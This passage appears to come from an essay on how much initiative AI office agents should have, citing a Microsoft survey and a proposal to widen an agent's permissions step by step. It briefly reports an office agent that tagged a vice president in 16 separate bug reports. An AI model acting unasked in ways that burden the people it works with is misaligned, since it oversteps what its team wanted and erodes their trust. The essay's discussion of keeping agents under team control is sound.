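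Office workers do not agree on these choices either. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and listed 75 qualities of a good co-worker. They then had 732 employees rate these qualities for a human colleague and another 802 rate the same qualities, identically worded, for an AI. Respondents disagreed over whether an AI should show warmth, take initiative or own the outcomes of its work. The survey measured what people at one technology company want, which may differ from what helps them work well. The interviews about the office agent are similarly limited because they rely on users' own accounts and include no comparison team with a less sociable or less active version.

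Qadri and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a team starts with an agent that does little unasked and allows it more initiative as it proves competent. Some teams had already done this by treating the agent like a new employee and giving it low-risk work. The agent would begin as Shneiderman's tool and move towards Woods's team player, and the team would decide how far it went.

People earn trust in a way that may not work for machines. A manager who sees a new employee do a hard job well can reasonably expect competence at easier ones. One user of the office agent found that it did some things very well and others very badly, to a degree that is rare in one person. It was excellent at debugging, but it pestered a vice president by tagging them in 16 separate bug reports. A team would therefore have to extend the agent's permissions one task at a time, which is also how the FAA classifies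 automation.
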